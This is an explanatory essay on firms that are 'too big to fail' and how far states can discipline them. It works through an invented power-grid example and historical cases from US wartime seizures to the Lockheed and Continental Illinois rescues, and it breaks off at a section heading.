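# Too-big-to-fail firms and the states that depend on them

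## What it means for a state to depend on a firm

"Too big to fail" describes a firm whose collapse would do so much harm that people expect the state to prevent it. The phrase became common in American banking in the 1980s, but the situation is older and not limited to banks. States have also depended on particular railways, arms makers, power companies and, lately, AI developers. Such a firm is indispensable when the state cannot replace its output in time.

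In March 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told the Senate that some financial institutions had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute. *Holder* (Childress, 2013) reported that the Justice Department had considered the economic fallout of charging major banks. The state's reluctance is puzzling because a state has courts, police and the power to tax, and no company has any of these.

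The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A depends more on B the more A wants what B can supply, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A state and a firm can depend on each other, since an electricity company needs licences, land rights and police protection from the state that needs its electricity. Emerson also listed four ways to restore the balance, which for a state mean needing less of the product, finding another supplier, making the firm want more from the state, or closing off the firm's other customers. All four are slow, so they will help a state little in an emergency unless it started on them beforehand.

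Emerson's "actors" can be groups as well as persons, but a firm is hard to treat as a single actor. The state needs only the electricity from a power company, and most of the people who produce it don't own the company.

### What a rescue can protect

Shareholders own the firm, with rights to its profits and votes. Creditors have lent it money, and managers run it. A bailout is public money, guarantees or cheap credit that keep a failing firm running, and it can protect any or none of these groups.

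Halden Grid, an invented company, runs the only high-voltage network in its country. It owes bondholders $12 billion. After a run of bad investments, its whole business is worth $9 billion, so it cannot pay. The government has at least three ways to keep the power on.

The state can give Halden $4 billion and ask for nothing in return. The business and the cash are then worth $13 billion together, against $12 billion of debt. The bondholders get their money, the managers keep their jobs, and the old owners' shares, which were worthless the day before, are worth $1 billion.

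The state can instead put in the same $4 billion, cancel the old shares, issue new ones to itself and dismiss the board. The bondholders are still paid in full, but the old shareholders get nothing. This is a nationalization, because the state now owns the company.

The state can instead rescue Halden without spending public money, by cancelling the old shares and turning $4 billion of the bonds into new shares. This procedure is called a bail-in. Halden then owes $8 billion, and the former bondholders own a company worth $1 billion after its debts, so they have lost $3 billion in total.

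The same engineers run the same lines in all three versions, and in each one the state had to save Halden. The need to save the firm doesn't determine whether its owners should end up with a billion dollars.

The choice also affects how people behave before any rescue. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Cancelling the shares removes the owners' hope of a rescue, but some moral hazard remains if the bondholders always get paid. Bondholders who expect that have little reason to ask what Halden does with their money, so they lend at low interest rates. The owners keep the savings in good years, so they can gain from the expectation of a rescue even if the rescue itself would leave them with nothing.

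American bank rescues before 2008 were mostly about protecting creditors. *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-to-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010), a staff report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, defines a bank as too big to fail when regulators think it too important to fail in a disorderly way without protecting at least some creditors whom the ordinary safety net leaves out. The definition doesn't mention owners. In the staff's account of First Pennsylvania, a Philadelphia bank that nearly failed in 1980, creditors, managers and owners fared differently. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, lent the bank $325 million, free of interest for five years, and every depositor and creditor was protected. The agency replaced most of the senior executives and directors. The owners kept their shares, but the agency took warrants, which are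 rights to buy shares, covering a majority of the stock.

### The steps of discipline

Discipline here means any state action that makes owners or managers lose money, control or liberty. The steps below run roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Step | Who loses what | Effect on production |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Owners lose money | None, unless the firm cannot pay |
| Prosecution | Managers risk prison; the firm risks a conviction | None directly, but a conviction may cost the firm a licence or its lenders |
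| Loss of contracts | Owners lose future income | The state itself goes without the product |
| Removal of managers | Managers lose their posts | A short disruption if the successors know the work |
| Wiping out of shares | Owners lose their investment and their votes | None in itself |
| Seizure | Owners lose control, often for a limited time, and may keep title | Depends on whether staff and suppliers carry on |
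| Closure | Owners lose the business; managers and staff lose their jobs | Production ends |

The order is only rough, since a manager would rather lose a post than go to prison. More importantly, the right-hand column does not get steadily worse from top to bottom. Wiping out the shares is about the harshest thing a state can do to an owner, but it need not interrupt the firm's work. Cancelling a contract seems like ordinary commerce, but if the firm is the only supplier, the state loses its supply. A state that says it can't punish an indispensable firm may therefore be right about closing it but wrong about wiping out its shares.

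### What it costs to stop production

Suppose Halden has recovered, and its managers then break safety law on the owners' instructions. The government thinks disciplining them would be worth $5 billion, mostly because other firms would take more care to avoid accidents. An outage costs the country $2 billion a month, and building a replacement would take 18 months.

If disciplining Halden stops production for 18 months, the outage costs 18 × $2 billion, or $36 billion. The benefit is only $5 billion, so the government will sensibly leave the firm alone. But if it can put in a new manager who has the network running again in a month, discipline costs $2 billion and leaves the country $3 billion better off. The offence and the country's need for electricity are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how long the interruption lasts. Discipline is worthwhile if the outage is shorter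 than two and a half months.

The takeover costs only $2 billion if the new manager can do the job. If it fails, the country waits the full 18 months for a replacement, which adds $34 billion. The expected cost therefore passes $5 billion once the chance of failure exceeds about 9%. A government has to be more than 90% sure of its new manager before it moves, which is hard for people who have never run a grid.

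These estimates are rough. The cost of an outage rarely stays the same from month to month, because stocks and backup generators limit the early losses and customers later find alternatives. The $5 billion benefit is the least certain figure, because nobody can observe the accidents that deterrence prevents. But it would have to be more than seven times as large to justify the full 18 months, so moderate errors in it would not change the conclusion. Halden's owners can do the same arithmetic, and if they believe that the government has no way to replace the managers, they know roughly how much they can get away with.

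### Four questions for each case

The example suggests four things to find out whenever a state confronts a firm that it needs:

1. Can the output be replaced in time?
2. Can the owner be removed while the work goes on?
3. Does the law give a power ready for use?
4. Can the owner hurt the state elsewhere?

They are a working aid for comparing cases and not an established theory. They carry no weights, and they overlap.

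Bank regulators have thought most carefully about whether a firm can be replaced. *Recovery and Resolution Planning for Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, sets out a test for "critical functions" such as payments and deposit-taking. It directs authorities to consider what harm a sudden stop would do to outsiders, then whether other suppliers could step in, and then whether this particular firm is large enough in the market for its failure to matter. Authorities must also consider how soon customers would need a substitute to avoid serious disruption, and how quickly customers could switch to one. A firm is indispensable to the extent that switching would take longer than customers can wait. The guidance treats this as a matter of degree and warns that the answer can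 change with circumstances, since rivals that could take over one bank's customers in a normal year may be in trouble themselves during a general crisis. It also states that calling a function critical does not mean that everyone with a claim on the firm will be protected.

Whether a firm's work can continue without its owner depends on who knows how to run it. Eaton and Gersovitz (1982) model this in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations from Perfect Capital Mobility*, where a country's output depends on capital, labour and management. If the government seizes a foreign company, it gets the plant, but the foreign managers leave and it must run the plant with the managers it already has. It compares what it would produce that way, less any penalty that foreigners impose, with its income if it leaves the company alone. Having more domestic managers makes seizure more attractive. In one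 standard version of the output equation, a country with none would produce nothing after a seizure and so would have no reason to attempt one.

The assumption that management will leave is pessimistic, and it fits a foreign mine in the 1960s better than a domestic utility whose engineers live nearby. The owners of a domestic firm are usually the easiest people to do without, but a smaller number of people and systems are hard to replace. The bank guidance has a category for these, "critical shared services", with information technology as a main example. Customers never see these services, but the functions they do see stop without them. A state that takes over a firm and loses its computer systems has, on a smaller scale, the same problem as one that takes over a foreign mine and loses its managers.

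It matters whether a government already has the legal power to replace a firm's managers, because passing a law takes time. If Halden's government lacks that power, and the owners halt work for the four months the legislature needs to grant it, the one-month interruption becomes five months and the cost rises from $2 billion to $10 billion, which is twice the benefit. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US central bank during the 2008 crisis, said at the hearing recorded in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Too Big to Fail* (2010) that the United States had a similar gap, with no legal framework for closing a large failing financial firm in an orderly way if it was not a bank. In earlier testimony that ForexLive published, he said this left a choice between a bailout and a disorderly bankruptcy. He wanted the law to include, before anyone needed it, a procedure in which shareholders and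 creditors take losses and the managers are dismissed. Apart from the dismissals, that is close to the third version of the Halden rescue.

The last question is what leverage a firm has outside its main business with the state. Its owner may have other factories to close or a foreign government to call on. The firm may also have what Culpepper and Reinke (2014), in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, call an "outside option", which is enough income from other countries to withstand one government's sanctions. They argue that in 2008 a large British bank with most of its revenue abroad could refuse its government's preferred plan, while the big American banks, whose future profits lay in the United States, could not. The evidence is statistically thin, since it consists of a close comparison of two countries, with interviews and a shorter look at France and Germany. But it suggests that,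 contrary to the common view, the firm that matters most at home may not have the most power over the government, because a bank that earns all its income at home is also the easiest for that government to hurt.

### Two expectations

Scholars in one tradition expect a state's dependence on firms to protect the firms' owners. Governments need private investment for growth and jobs, and investors who dislike a policy invest less. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this an "automatic punishing recoil" because no one has to organize or threaten it. Officials anticipate it and choose milder policies. Woll (2016), who compared bank bailouts across countries, went further and found that the financial industry was strongest when it stayed collectively inactive and left governments to stabilize the economy.

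*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) uses a formal model to test the claim that the state depends on capital, and concludes that it is false in a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment. But investment can suffer while owners are expecting a policy that has not yet taken effect. If this also holds for single firms, a state that acts quickly risks losing less investment than one that announces a policy and then debates it for a year.

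The rival expectation is that dependence gives a state a reason to take the firm over. The more a country needs the output, the less it can tolerate an owner who might mismanage the firm, withhold the output or sell it to an enemy. Eaton and Gersovitz cite an estimate that between 1956 and 1972, governments of poorer countries took, without compensation, about a fifth by value of the foreign investment in their territory. A theory of the time, the "obsolescing bargain", predicted that such takeovers would become easier as host countries learned to run the businesses themselves. But Andersson notes that almost all countries stopped nationalizing the affiliates of multinational companies within about five years from the mid-1970s. This seems to contradict the theory, since those countries had presumably not become less able to run the businesses.

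Years without open conflict do little to decide between the two. In Eaton and Gersovitz's basic model, where everyone has perfect foresight, seizures never happen because investors keep their stakes below the level at which a government would gain from seizing them. Lindblom's recoil also works through anticipation, because governments avoid policies they expect to trigger it. If no one punishes or seizes anything in a country, its owners may therefore be safe or just careful. Open conflicts are better evidence, though some kinds are more useful than others. Culpepper and Reinke found that British and American banks differed only among the healthy ones, since banks that needed the money to survive had to accept whatever terms they got. When the owner of a bankrupt firm loses everything, that is weak evidence that owners of indispensable firms are easy to discipline, because the owner had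 little left to defend. A harder test is whether a government can discipline a profitable firm that has broken the law and is able to refuse its terms.

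## 1917–1952: governments seize railways, mines and factories

Between 1917 and 1952 American presidents took over dozens of working businesses, mostly during the two world wars. Some of the owners were in no financial trouble and had refused a government order, so their cases are closer to the harder test than the rescue of a bankrupt firm is.

John Blackman's *Presidential Seizure in Labor Disputes* gives the standard count of 71 seizures, beginning with Abraham Lincoln's seizure of a Pennsylvania railway in 1864 (Ragan 1968). *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman 2020) puts the number during the Second World War alone at more than four dozen. In his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (FindLaw), Justice Felix Frankfurter counted 11 industrial seizures by Woodrow Wilson and 12 by Franklin Roosevelt before June 1943, so most of Blackman's 71 probably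 came after that date.

| Property | In government hands | What led to it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | December 1917 – March 1920 | Poor coordination and a threatened strike | Existing staff under a federal director general |
| Smith & Wesson (guns) | From 1918 | Employer refused a labour board's ruling | War Department |
| North American Aviation | June – July 1941 | Union refused to call off a strike | Existing managers under the Army |
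| Air Associates (aircraft parts) | October – December 1941 | Employer refused to deal with the union | Army, then a new company president |
| S. A. Woods (shells, machinery) | August 1942 – August 1945 | Employer refused a labour board's ruling | Another company |
| Coal mines | May – October 1943 | Strike | Existing managers as federal agents |
| Montgomery Ward (mail order) | April – May 1944; December 1944 – October 1945 | Employer refused a labour board's ruling | Commerce Department, then the Army |
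| Soft-coal mines | May 1946 – June 1947 | Strike | Existing managers under the Interior Department |
| Steel mills | April – June 1952 | Companies rejected a board's terms and the union called a strike | The companies' own presidents |

Employers' defiance led to four of these nine seizures and strikes to three, while the railways and the steel mills were mixed cases. These well-known cases are not a fair sample of the 71, and strikes probably account for a bigger share of the full list. FEE, a libertarian publisher, notes that Harry Truman took 28 properties in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, a period of very large strikes, and that these included whole industries such as meat packing. The two causes also overlap, because a company that defied a ruling usually had a union about to walk out.

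### How a seizure worked

In the Second World War, most labor disputes went first to the National War Labor Board, a panel of employers, union representatives and members of the public. The board ruled on wages and contracts but could not enforce its rulings. If a company or union refused to obey, the board referred the dispute to the president, who could order a department to seize the company's property.

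Once officials recommended a seizure, it could happen very quickly. On October 30, 1941, the War Department recommended seizing Air Associates. Roosevelt signed the order within hours, and an Army Air Forces colonel took possession the next morning, according to *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), the Army's official history of its dealings with labour.

The officer in charge normally asked the managers to stay. In one order, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let them carry on "to the maximum degree possible". When the government took most of the country's coal mines in May 1943, it required mine officials to act as its agents, flew the American flag at every mine and put up placards reading "United States Property!", according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

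The workers usually came back too. In 1943, a feud between two unions closed 13 tanneries in and around Salem, Massachusetts. On the day the Army reopened them, 82% of the workforce reported for work.

The officer had little control over wages. The War Labor Disputes Act of June 1943, also known as the Smith-Connally Act, required the seizing department to keep the existing terms of employment, with a few exceptions. If the dispute was about those terms, the department applied the board's ruling instead. Fairchild and Grossman describe this as awkward, because the board had written its rulings broadly and expected the two sides to settle the details.

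The government handed the plant back once the dispute or the war ended. Congress sometimes set a deadline, such as 60 days after the plant returned to efficient production.

A seizure was quick largely because little changed inside the plant, where the same engineers and foremen kept running operations. This supports the idea that a state can do without an owner for a while, but it is not evidence that a state can do without the managers.

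### Seizures aimed at strikers

In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, workers at North American Aviation in California went on strike while a federal board was still considering their complaints. The government sent more than 2,500 troops with fixed bayonets to break up the picket lines. The local draft board also cancelled some strikers' exemptions from military service (Pencavel 2025, *American Workers' Experience with Socialism During the World Wars*). The strike soon ended, and the company, which had not defied the government, got its factory running again.

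The Army knew that employers could benefit from a seizure. Fairchild and Grossman write that when a union was at fault, managers saw the seizure as a chance to punish strike leaders, tighten discipline or weaken the union. Unions, in turn, tried to use the Army to get rid of unfriendly supervisors when the employer was at fault.

Some of the seized businesses weren't indispensable. The Salem tanneries, for example, processed leather for pocketbooks and other civilian goods. A War Department labour official wrote privately that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such". It wanted to uphold the rule against wartime strikes, and feared that one successful challenge would encourage others.

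Truman seized the soft-coal mines in May 1946, and his interior secretary, Julius Krug, signed a contract that gave the miners a welfare fund the owners had resisted. When the miners stopped work again that November, the courts treated the government as their employer and fined the union $3.5 million for contempt. The Supreme Court later ruled that the union would owe most of the fine only if it disobeyed the court order. The owners lost the dispute over the fund, but the state helped them against the next strike.

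### Employers who refused

Smith & Wesson required its workers to sign a promise not to join a union. The Supreme Court had upheld such promises in 1917, but President Wilson's labour board ruled against them for the duration of the war. Smith & Wesson refused to comply, so Wilson had the War Department take the plant. The telegraph company Western Union also refused to follow a similar ruling, and the government took over the country's telephone and telegraph lines.

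Air Associates is a more instructive case because the state tried to change the management. The firm had repeatedly challenged its workers' choice of union. The Air Forces threatened to cancel the firm's contracts, then found they couldn't quickly move the orders elsewhere. After the government seized the firm, the War Department pressed the directors to replace the managers, and arranged advance payments and easier terms from the firm's main bank lenders. The directors reluctantly agreed. The new president signed a union contract on December 26, 1941, and the Army left three days later.

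Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it recovered only after the old managers regained control in April 1942. The state got its way on the labour contract but lost some of the output it had wanted to protect. One small company is not enough evidence for a general conclusion, but this outcome is what one would fear from the Halden example.

The president and vice president of S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made artillery shells and woodworking machinery, held a controlling interest, so the government had no independent board to pressure. They had refused three terms that the National War Labor Board ordered, including a rule that union members remain members. The union hadn't struck, and the shell plant was at full production when the Army took it over in August 1942.

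The owners would not cooperate, so after about six weeks the Army decided to hand the plant to the Murray Company of Texas, which made cotton-processing machinery and accepted the union's terms. Murray ran the business for the rest of the war. This is the best American evidence from the period that a state can remove an uncooperative owner and keep the work going, even with a replacement from a different trade.

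The arrangement freed the state from the previous owner's terms, but officials hadn't foreseen that it would make the state dependent on those of the new operator, the Murray Company. By late in the war the Army could buy shells more cheaply elsewhere and wanted to stop ordering from the plant. But the lumber industry now needed the plant's woodworking machines, and the company was reluctant to make them without the more profitable shell contracts. The War Department kept ordering shells, partly because closing the plant would have damaged the department's labour policy.

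Sewell Avery, the head of Montgomery Ward, resisted longest. His mail-order company had 600 stores and 78,000 employees. He defied the labour board's order to renew a union contract, and in April 1944 the Commerce Department seized the Chicago headquarters. Soldiers carried Avery out of his office in a sitting position, with his arms crossed, but he went on managing most of the company by telephone. A Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans thought the seizure a mistake, and the government withdrew within two weeks.

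Avery then refused again, and in December the Army took over properties in nine cities. This time it impounded the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. A district court ruled the seizure illegal, which delayed action on the union's demands until an appeals court reversed the decision in June 1945. The government had put most of those demands into effect by the time it returned the properties in October, after ten months. It had won on the terms of work, but the dispute had caused it considerable embarrassment and Avery kept control of the company.

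The company's own claims had helped the government's case. To get scarce supplies, it had told wartime officials that it was essential, but it then argued that it had too little to do with the war to be seized. Attorney General Francis Biddle cited the supplies it had received as evidence of its importance.

### Who kept the profits

The railway owners did well financially. Wilson took the lines in December 1917 under the Army Appropriations Act of 1916. According to the Democracy Collaborative's *History of Nationalization in the US*, some companies had refused to work with the wartime coordinating board, and a strike was possible. Under a March 1918 law, the government paid each company a yearly rent based on its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The owners received this rent whether or not their railway earned that much under federal control, so taxpayers bore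 the risk.

According to Pencavel, 855 small "short-line" railways complained to Congress that Wilson had left them out of the seizure, and Congress extended it to cover them over his objections. Because these owners wanted to be included, it is hard to describe the seizure as discipline.

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property. *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) concerned how this rule applied to a business that was losing money. The government held Pewee's mine from May 1 to October 12, 1943, and the mine lost $36,128.96 during that period. A lower court found that $2,241.26 of the loss came from government operation, mainly from a wage increase that the labour board had recommended, and awarded the company that amount. The government appealed.

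All nine justices agreed that the government had taken the property, even though the same managers stayed. They ruled five to four that it owed the $2,241.26, but the five disagreed about why. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that a government which runs a business is entitled to its profits and must bear its losses, as a private operator would, even if Pewee might have lost more on its own. Justice Stanley Reed would have charged the government only for losses that its own actions had caused. He warned that Black's rule would be disastrous when the state had to take over a railway or mine with a long history of losses.

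Black's rule never had a majority, and Pewee had not appealed for the other 94% of its loss, so the case did not settle whether the government owed the rest. The question matters most for a failing firm, because under Black's rule a state that seizes one to keep it running also takes on its losses, leaving the owners better off than if the state had not intervened.

In March 1943 Britain nationalized Short Brothers, which built bombers and flying boats. Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, was dissatisfied with how the firm was run, so he used a wartime defence regulation to transfer all its shares to the government, which installed its own management. This was harsher on owners than the American seizures, which normally left them with title to their property.

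The shareholders received compensation at the market price of an ordinary holding. They argued that the whole company was worth more than the sum of its shares because owning all of them gave control. The House of Lords rejected that claim in *Short v Treasury Commissioners* (1948) because no single shareholder had control to sell. The shareholders permanently lost the company and any share in its later profits.

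### Why the steel seizure failed

Section 3 of the War Labor Disputes Act gave presidents clear power to seize any plant, mine or facility whose products the war effort might need. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* describes the act as a response to some 1,200 strikes in the months after the United States entered the war. Presidents lost the power to seize more plants when hostilities formally ended in December 1946, and lost the power to keep running those already seized six months later.

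Congress chose not to replace it. While drafting the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which still governs large strikes, the House voted down a seizure amendment by more than three to one. Employers and unions had each seen the other side use seizure, and Frankfurter noted that both were fiercely hostile to it.

Truman therefore had no ready power to seize plants when the steelworkers called a strike for April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The order was lenient to the owners. Managers were to stay in their jobs, the companies could go on paying dividends and interest, and Sawyer was to return the mills when he no longer needed them. Sawyer appointed the companies' presidents to run the mills for the government.

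The companies obeyed under protest and sued. They stood to lose control over the labour contract, since the order let Sawyer set the terms of employment.

On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No act authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had refused to authorize such seizures. He also held that the president's constitutional power as commander of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property at home to stop a labour dispute.

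Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has since had more influence than the majority opinion. He argued that a president's power is strongest when he acts with the authority of Congress, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. He placed the steel seizure in the weakest category. Justice William Douglas added that a seizure obliges the government to pay compensation, and that only Congress can raise the money.

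Congress could still have authorized a seizure of the steel companies. Black wrote that its power to do so was "beyond question", and Frankfurter counted at least 16 occasions since 1916 on which it had passed seizure laws, always with limits. The owners won because existing law gave Truman no power he could readily use and Congress did not create one, although he wrote to it twice in April asking it to consider the matter.

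The government had told the courts that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation. After the ruling, the steelworkers struck for about seven weeks. The country got through the strike, so officials had at least overstated how soon steel would run out. Governments that want to seize a firm have a reason to exaggerate their dependence on it, as do firms that want a rescue.

### The powers that remain

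Two US laws allowed the government to seize property in 1952, and Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of either. They called the procedure under one of them, the Defense Production Act of 1950, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that act's requisition power lapse in 1953.

The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act give the government milder powers. It can require a company to accept its orders and fill them before those of other customers, and it can allocate scarce materials. It can also use loans and purchases to build up new suppliers, which reduces dependence slowly. Wilfully refusing a priority order is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large company, but its executives would take the prison term seriously.

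The act works best when the government wants priority in buying something a firm already sells. It is much less clear that officials can use it to make a firm produce something it doesn't offer or drop its conditions of sale. That uncertainty matters for the government's 2026 threat to use the act against the AI developer Anthropic. The act no longer lets the government take over a firm's plant.

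The other law still allows seizure. A clause dating from the Selective Service Act of 1948, which is mainly about conscription, lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If the producer refuses or fails to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of the plant and run it, with fair compensation for the owner. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to three years in prison. Because the clause is aimed at suppliers who do not fill military orders, it would be of little use against a power company that endangered the public or a bank that broke the law.

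## 1971–1984: Lockheed, Continental Illinois and the idea of "too big to fail"

After the steel ruling, a president generally needed an act of Congress to take over a company. Rescue also replaced seizure partly because the emergencies had changed. Sewell Avery had plenty of money and refused an order, whereas Lockheed, Chrysler and the Continental Illinois bank were short of money, so the government could set conditions without sending soldiers.

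### Lockheed, Rolls-Royce and Penn Central

By 1971 Lockheed, a large military supplier, had spent $900 million on the TriStar, a 250-seat passenger jet, and was close to running out of cash. President Nixon's administration asked Congress to guarantee up to $250 million of bank loans, so that the government would repay the banks if Lockheed didn't. The House approved the guarantee by 192 votes to 189, according to Time's *The Lockheed Bailout Battle*, and the Senate by 49 to 48, according to Voteview's record of the roll call.

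The Pentagon's support was half-hearted. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, endorsed the plan but warned senators against the "precedent" of helping "any company that gets into trouble", as Time reported. He thought the threat to jobs might justify an exception. The *Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1971) also focused on the economy and employment, and didn't mention weapons. The Lockheed case is therefore weaker evidence about indispensable suppliers than it first appears.

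The act barred Lockheed from paying dividends on its common stock while it had guaranteed loans outstanding, unless the supervising board granted a waiver. Lockheed had to pay a fee and pledge property as security. The board could insist on new managers only if it found the old ones had been imprudent. The act gave the state no shares, so the owners kept the company and any gain from its recovery.

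Lockheed's guaranteed borrowing peaked at $245 million in September 1974. Elmer Staats, who ran Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Implementation of the Emergency Loan Guarantee Act* (1978) that ordinary bank credit replaced the guarantee in October 1977 and that the Treasury received about $30.5 million after expenses. Taxpayers had carried the risk of a much larger loss for six years, so that figure doesn't show that the terms were fair. In August 1975, a Senate committee asked GAO to investigate Lockheed's payments to foreign officials. Lockheed's chairman and president resigned in early 1976, but the guarantee continued.

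Rolls-Royce, which was developing the TriStar's engines, ran out of money first. It had about 80,000 employees, according to EBSCO. In February 1971 it went into receivership, which meant that an outsider took control of the company on behalf of its creditors. The British government announced on February 4 that it would buy the essential parts, and Parliament passed the necessary act within two weeks (UK Parliament, 1971). A new state-owned company, Rolls-Royce (1971) Ltd, acquired the aircraft-engine and turbine businesses. According to Hansard (1971), the minister told Parliament that national defence, joint projects with other countries, and airlines around the world depended on these businesses, and that the state would pay the receiver a negotiated "fair price".

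The British government had bought Rolls-Royce's production operations and left the old company with its debts. Shareholders could claim only what remained of the purchase price after the company paid its creditors. Congress had instead supported Lockheed as a whole and left it with its owners. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Rolls-Royce had already collapsed and Lockheed had not.

Penn Central, a railway that carried much of the freight in the American Northeast, went bankrupt in June 1970. Bankruptcy law held off its creditors, so court-appointed trustees could keep the trains running without a seizure or an immediate rescue. Conrail, a new company that Congress had created, took over the lines in 1976. Congress did not require any concessions from the old railways' shareholders when it set up Conrail, as GAO's *Statement for the Record by the Comptroller General of the United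 States* (1984) noted.

According to the same statement, this is much harder with a bank, because most of its lenders can take their money out the same day. When the carmaker Chrysler was failing, its lenders had a harder choice. They could demand overdue payments and take their chances in a bankruptcy court, or wait. They waited, which gave Congress two months to debate. Congress obtained concessions from workers, suppliers, creditors and shareholders, and the state received warrants that let it share in Chrysler's recovery.

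### The run on Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois, in Chicago, was the seventh-largest bank in the United States. Its lending to businesses grew from about $5 billion in 1976 to more than $14 billion in 1981, according to *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Illinois law prevented banks from opening branches, so Continental had few ordinary savers and borrowed from other banks and large investors, often for very short periods. It also bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans, many of them nearly worthless, from Penn Square, a small Oklahoma bank that failed in July 1982.

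The regulators tried to discipline Continental soon afterwards. According to the journalist William Greider, whose account the FDIC's history repeats, Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker urged the directors to change the bank's management and lending policy, but they refused. William Isaac, the FDIC's chairman, remembered them replying that "this will be the end of the bank and you will be to blame". The regulators could have issued formal orders but did not dare to.

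C. T. Conover, who supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency, gave Congress a different explanation, saying that the top managers had seemed capable and that removing them had looked unnecessary. If Greider's account is right, this episode is better evidence of an indispensable firm's power than the later rescue is, because in 1982 Continental could still refuse. The regulators could act but feared that doing so would cause the failure they wanted to prevent.

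In early May 1984, rumours spread that Continental Illinois was about to fail. Federal insurance covered only about 15% of its deposits, and its large lenders were owed far more than the $100,000 limit. Carlson and Rose (2016), in *Can a Bank Run Be Stopped?*, used daily records to show that the bank lost 30% of its funding in nine days. For comparison, Washington Mutual lost 10% of its deposits in about two weeks during the 2008 crisis. A $4.5 billion credit line from 16 large banks failed to stop the run on Continental.

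On May 17 the FDIC and a group of banks put in $2 billion, and the Federal Reserve offered any further cash Continental might need. The FDIC also promised that all depositors and other general creditors would get their money back in full.

In October, Isaac (1984) told Congress in *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank* that this first package had worked "precisely as intended". His own figures suggest otherwise, since the bank's emergency borrowing fell from $9.4 billion to $8.2 billion in the first month but had risen to $12.6 billion by July 26. Isaac blamed hostile press stories and uncertainty about the permanent solution. Carlson and Rose found that in this second phase, banks with a large share of their own assets in Continental were more likely to withdraw, despite the promise. Some probably doubted the promise, and others may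 not have wanted to explain to their own customers why they were still lending to Continental.

### Who paid for Continental

The regulators spent two months looking for a buyer and found none. Under the plan they announced in July, the FDIC agreed to take loans that Continental valued at $4.5 billion, and paid by taking over $3.5 billion of the bank's debt to the Federal Reserve. The bank lost the $1 billion difference, and the FDIC replaced that capital by buying $1 billion of preferred shares in the parent company. Most of those shares would convert into 80% of the common stock.

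People called this a nationalization, and financially it was close to one. But the FDIC couldn't vote its main block of shares, which would gain voting rights only after being sold to someone else. The agency could object to directors and veto a merger, but it left decisions about lending and pay to the managers.

The old owners kept the other 20%, but the FDIC could take one of their shares for every $20 it lost on the loans, and all of them if it lost about $800 million. In October 1989 it took them all for a total of $403, according to its case study *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company*. These terms were severe, because the bank had been solvent on paper when the rescue began, with $2.2 billion of capital and reserves.

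Some shareholders avoided a total loss. When Time published *Betting Billions on a Bank*, the share price had dropped from 25¼ to 4½ in less than a year, but GAO pointed out that investors who sold in the first week of the run got prices not far below those of early May. The plan also gave existing shareholders the right to buy, at $4.50 each, new shares that the FDIC could not take away.

The regulators replaced the chairman and the chief executive. By December, nine of the 14 remaining outside directors had agreed to leave at the next annual meeting. But the FDIC had neither the staff nor the expertise to collect billions of dollars in oil and shipping loans, so it still needed the bank's specialists. It paid Continental to collect the loans, and the bank assigned more than 250 employees to the work, with bonuses for recovering more.

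All the depositors and general creditors got their money back, and so did the parent company's bondholders, whom the FDIC had not meant to help. The FDIC wanted to put its capital directly into the bank, but the bond contracts forbade this without the bondholders' consent. Many of the bonds belonged to whoever physically held them, so nobody could quickly find the owners, and the FDIC had to pass the money through the parent company. Isaac called the issue largely academic, because the parent had other assets roughly equal to its debts. In 1987 Congress let the FDIC set up a temporary "bridge bank" to take over a failed bank's business, which made such problems easier to avoid. By 1988 the agency was putting money into failing banks without going through their parents.

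The rescue eventually cost the FDIC about $1.1 billion, roughly 3% of Continental's assets. Premiums from other banks fund the FDIC, so taxpayers did not pay directly.

It is unclear whether every creditor needed full protection. Almost 2,300 small banks had money in Continental, and 66 of them had more at stake there than their entire capital. Congressional staff replied that these figures overstated the danger, since some of the money was insured and a liquidation would have recovered part of the rest. Isaac answered that the small banks would still have lost more than $1 billion. Studies of other banks' share prices offer mixed and mostly weak evidence that investors expected the trouble to spread, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*. But Carlson and Rose think that some money market funds, which many people consider as safe as cash, would very probably have suffered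 losses. The regulators had to decide within a few days, without this later research.

### Eleven banks

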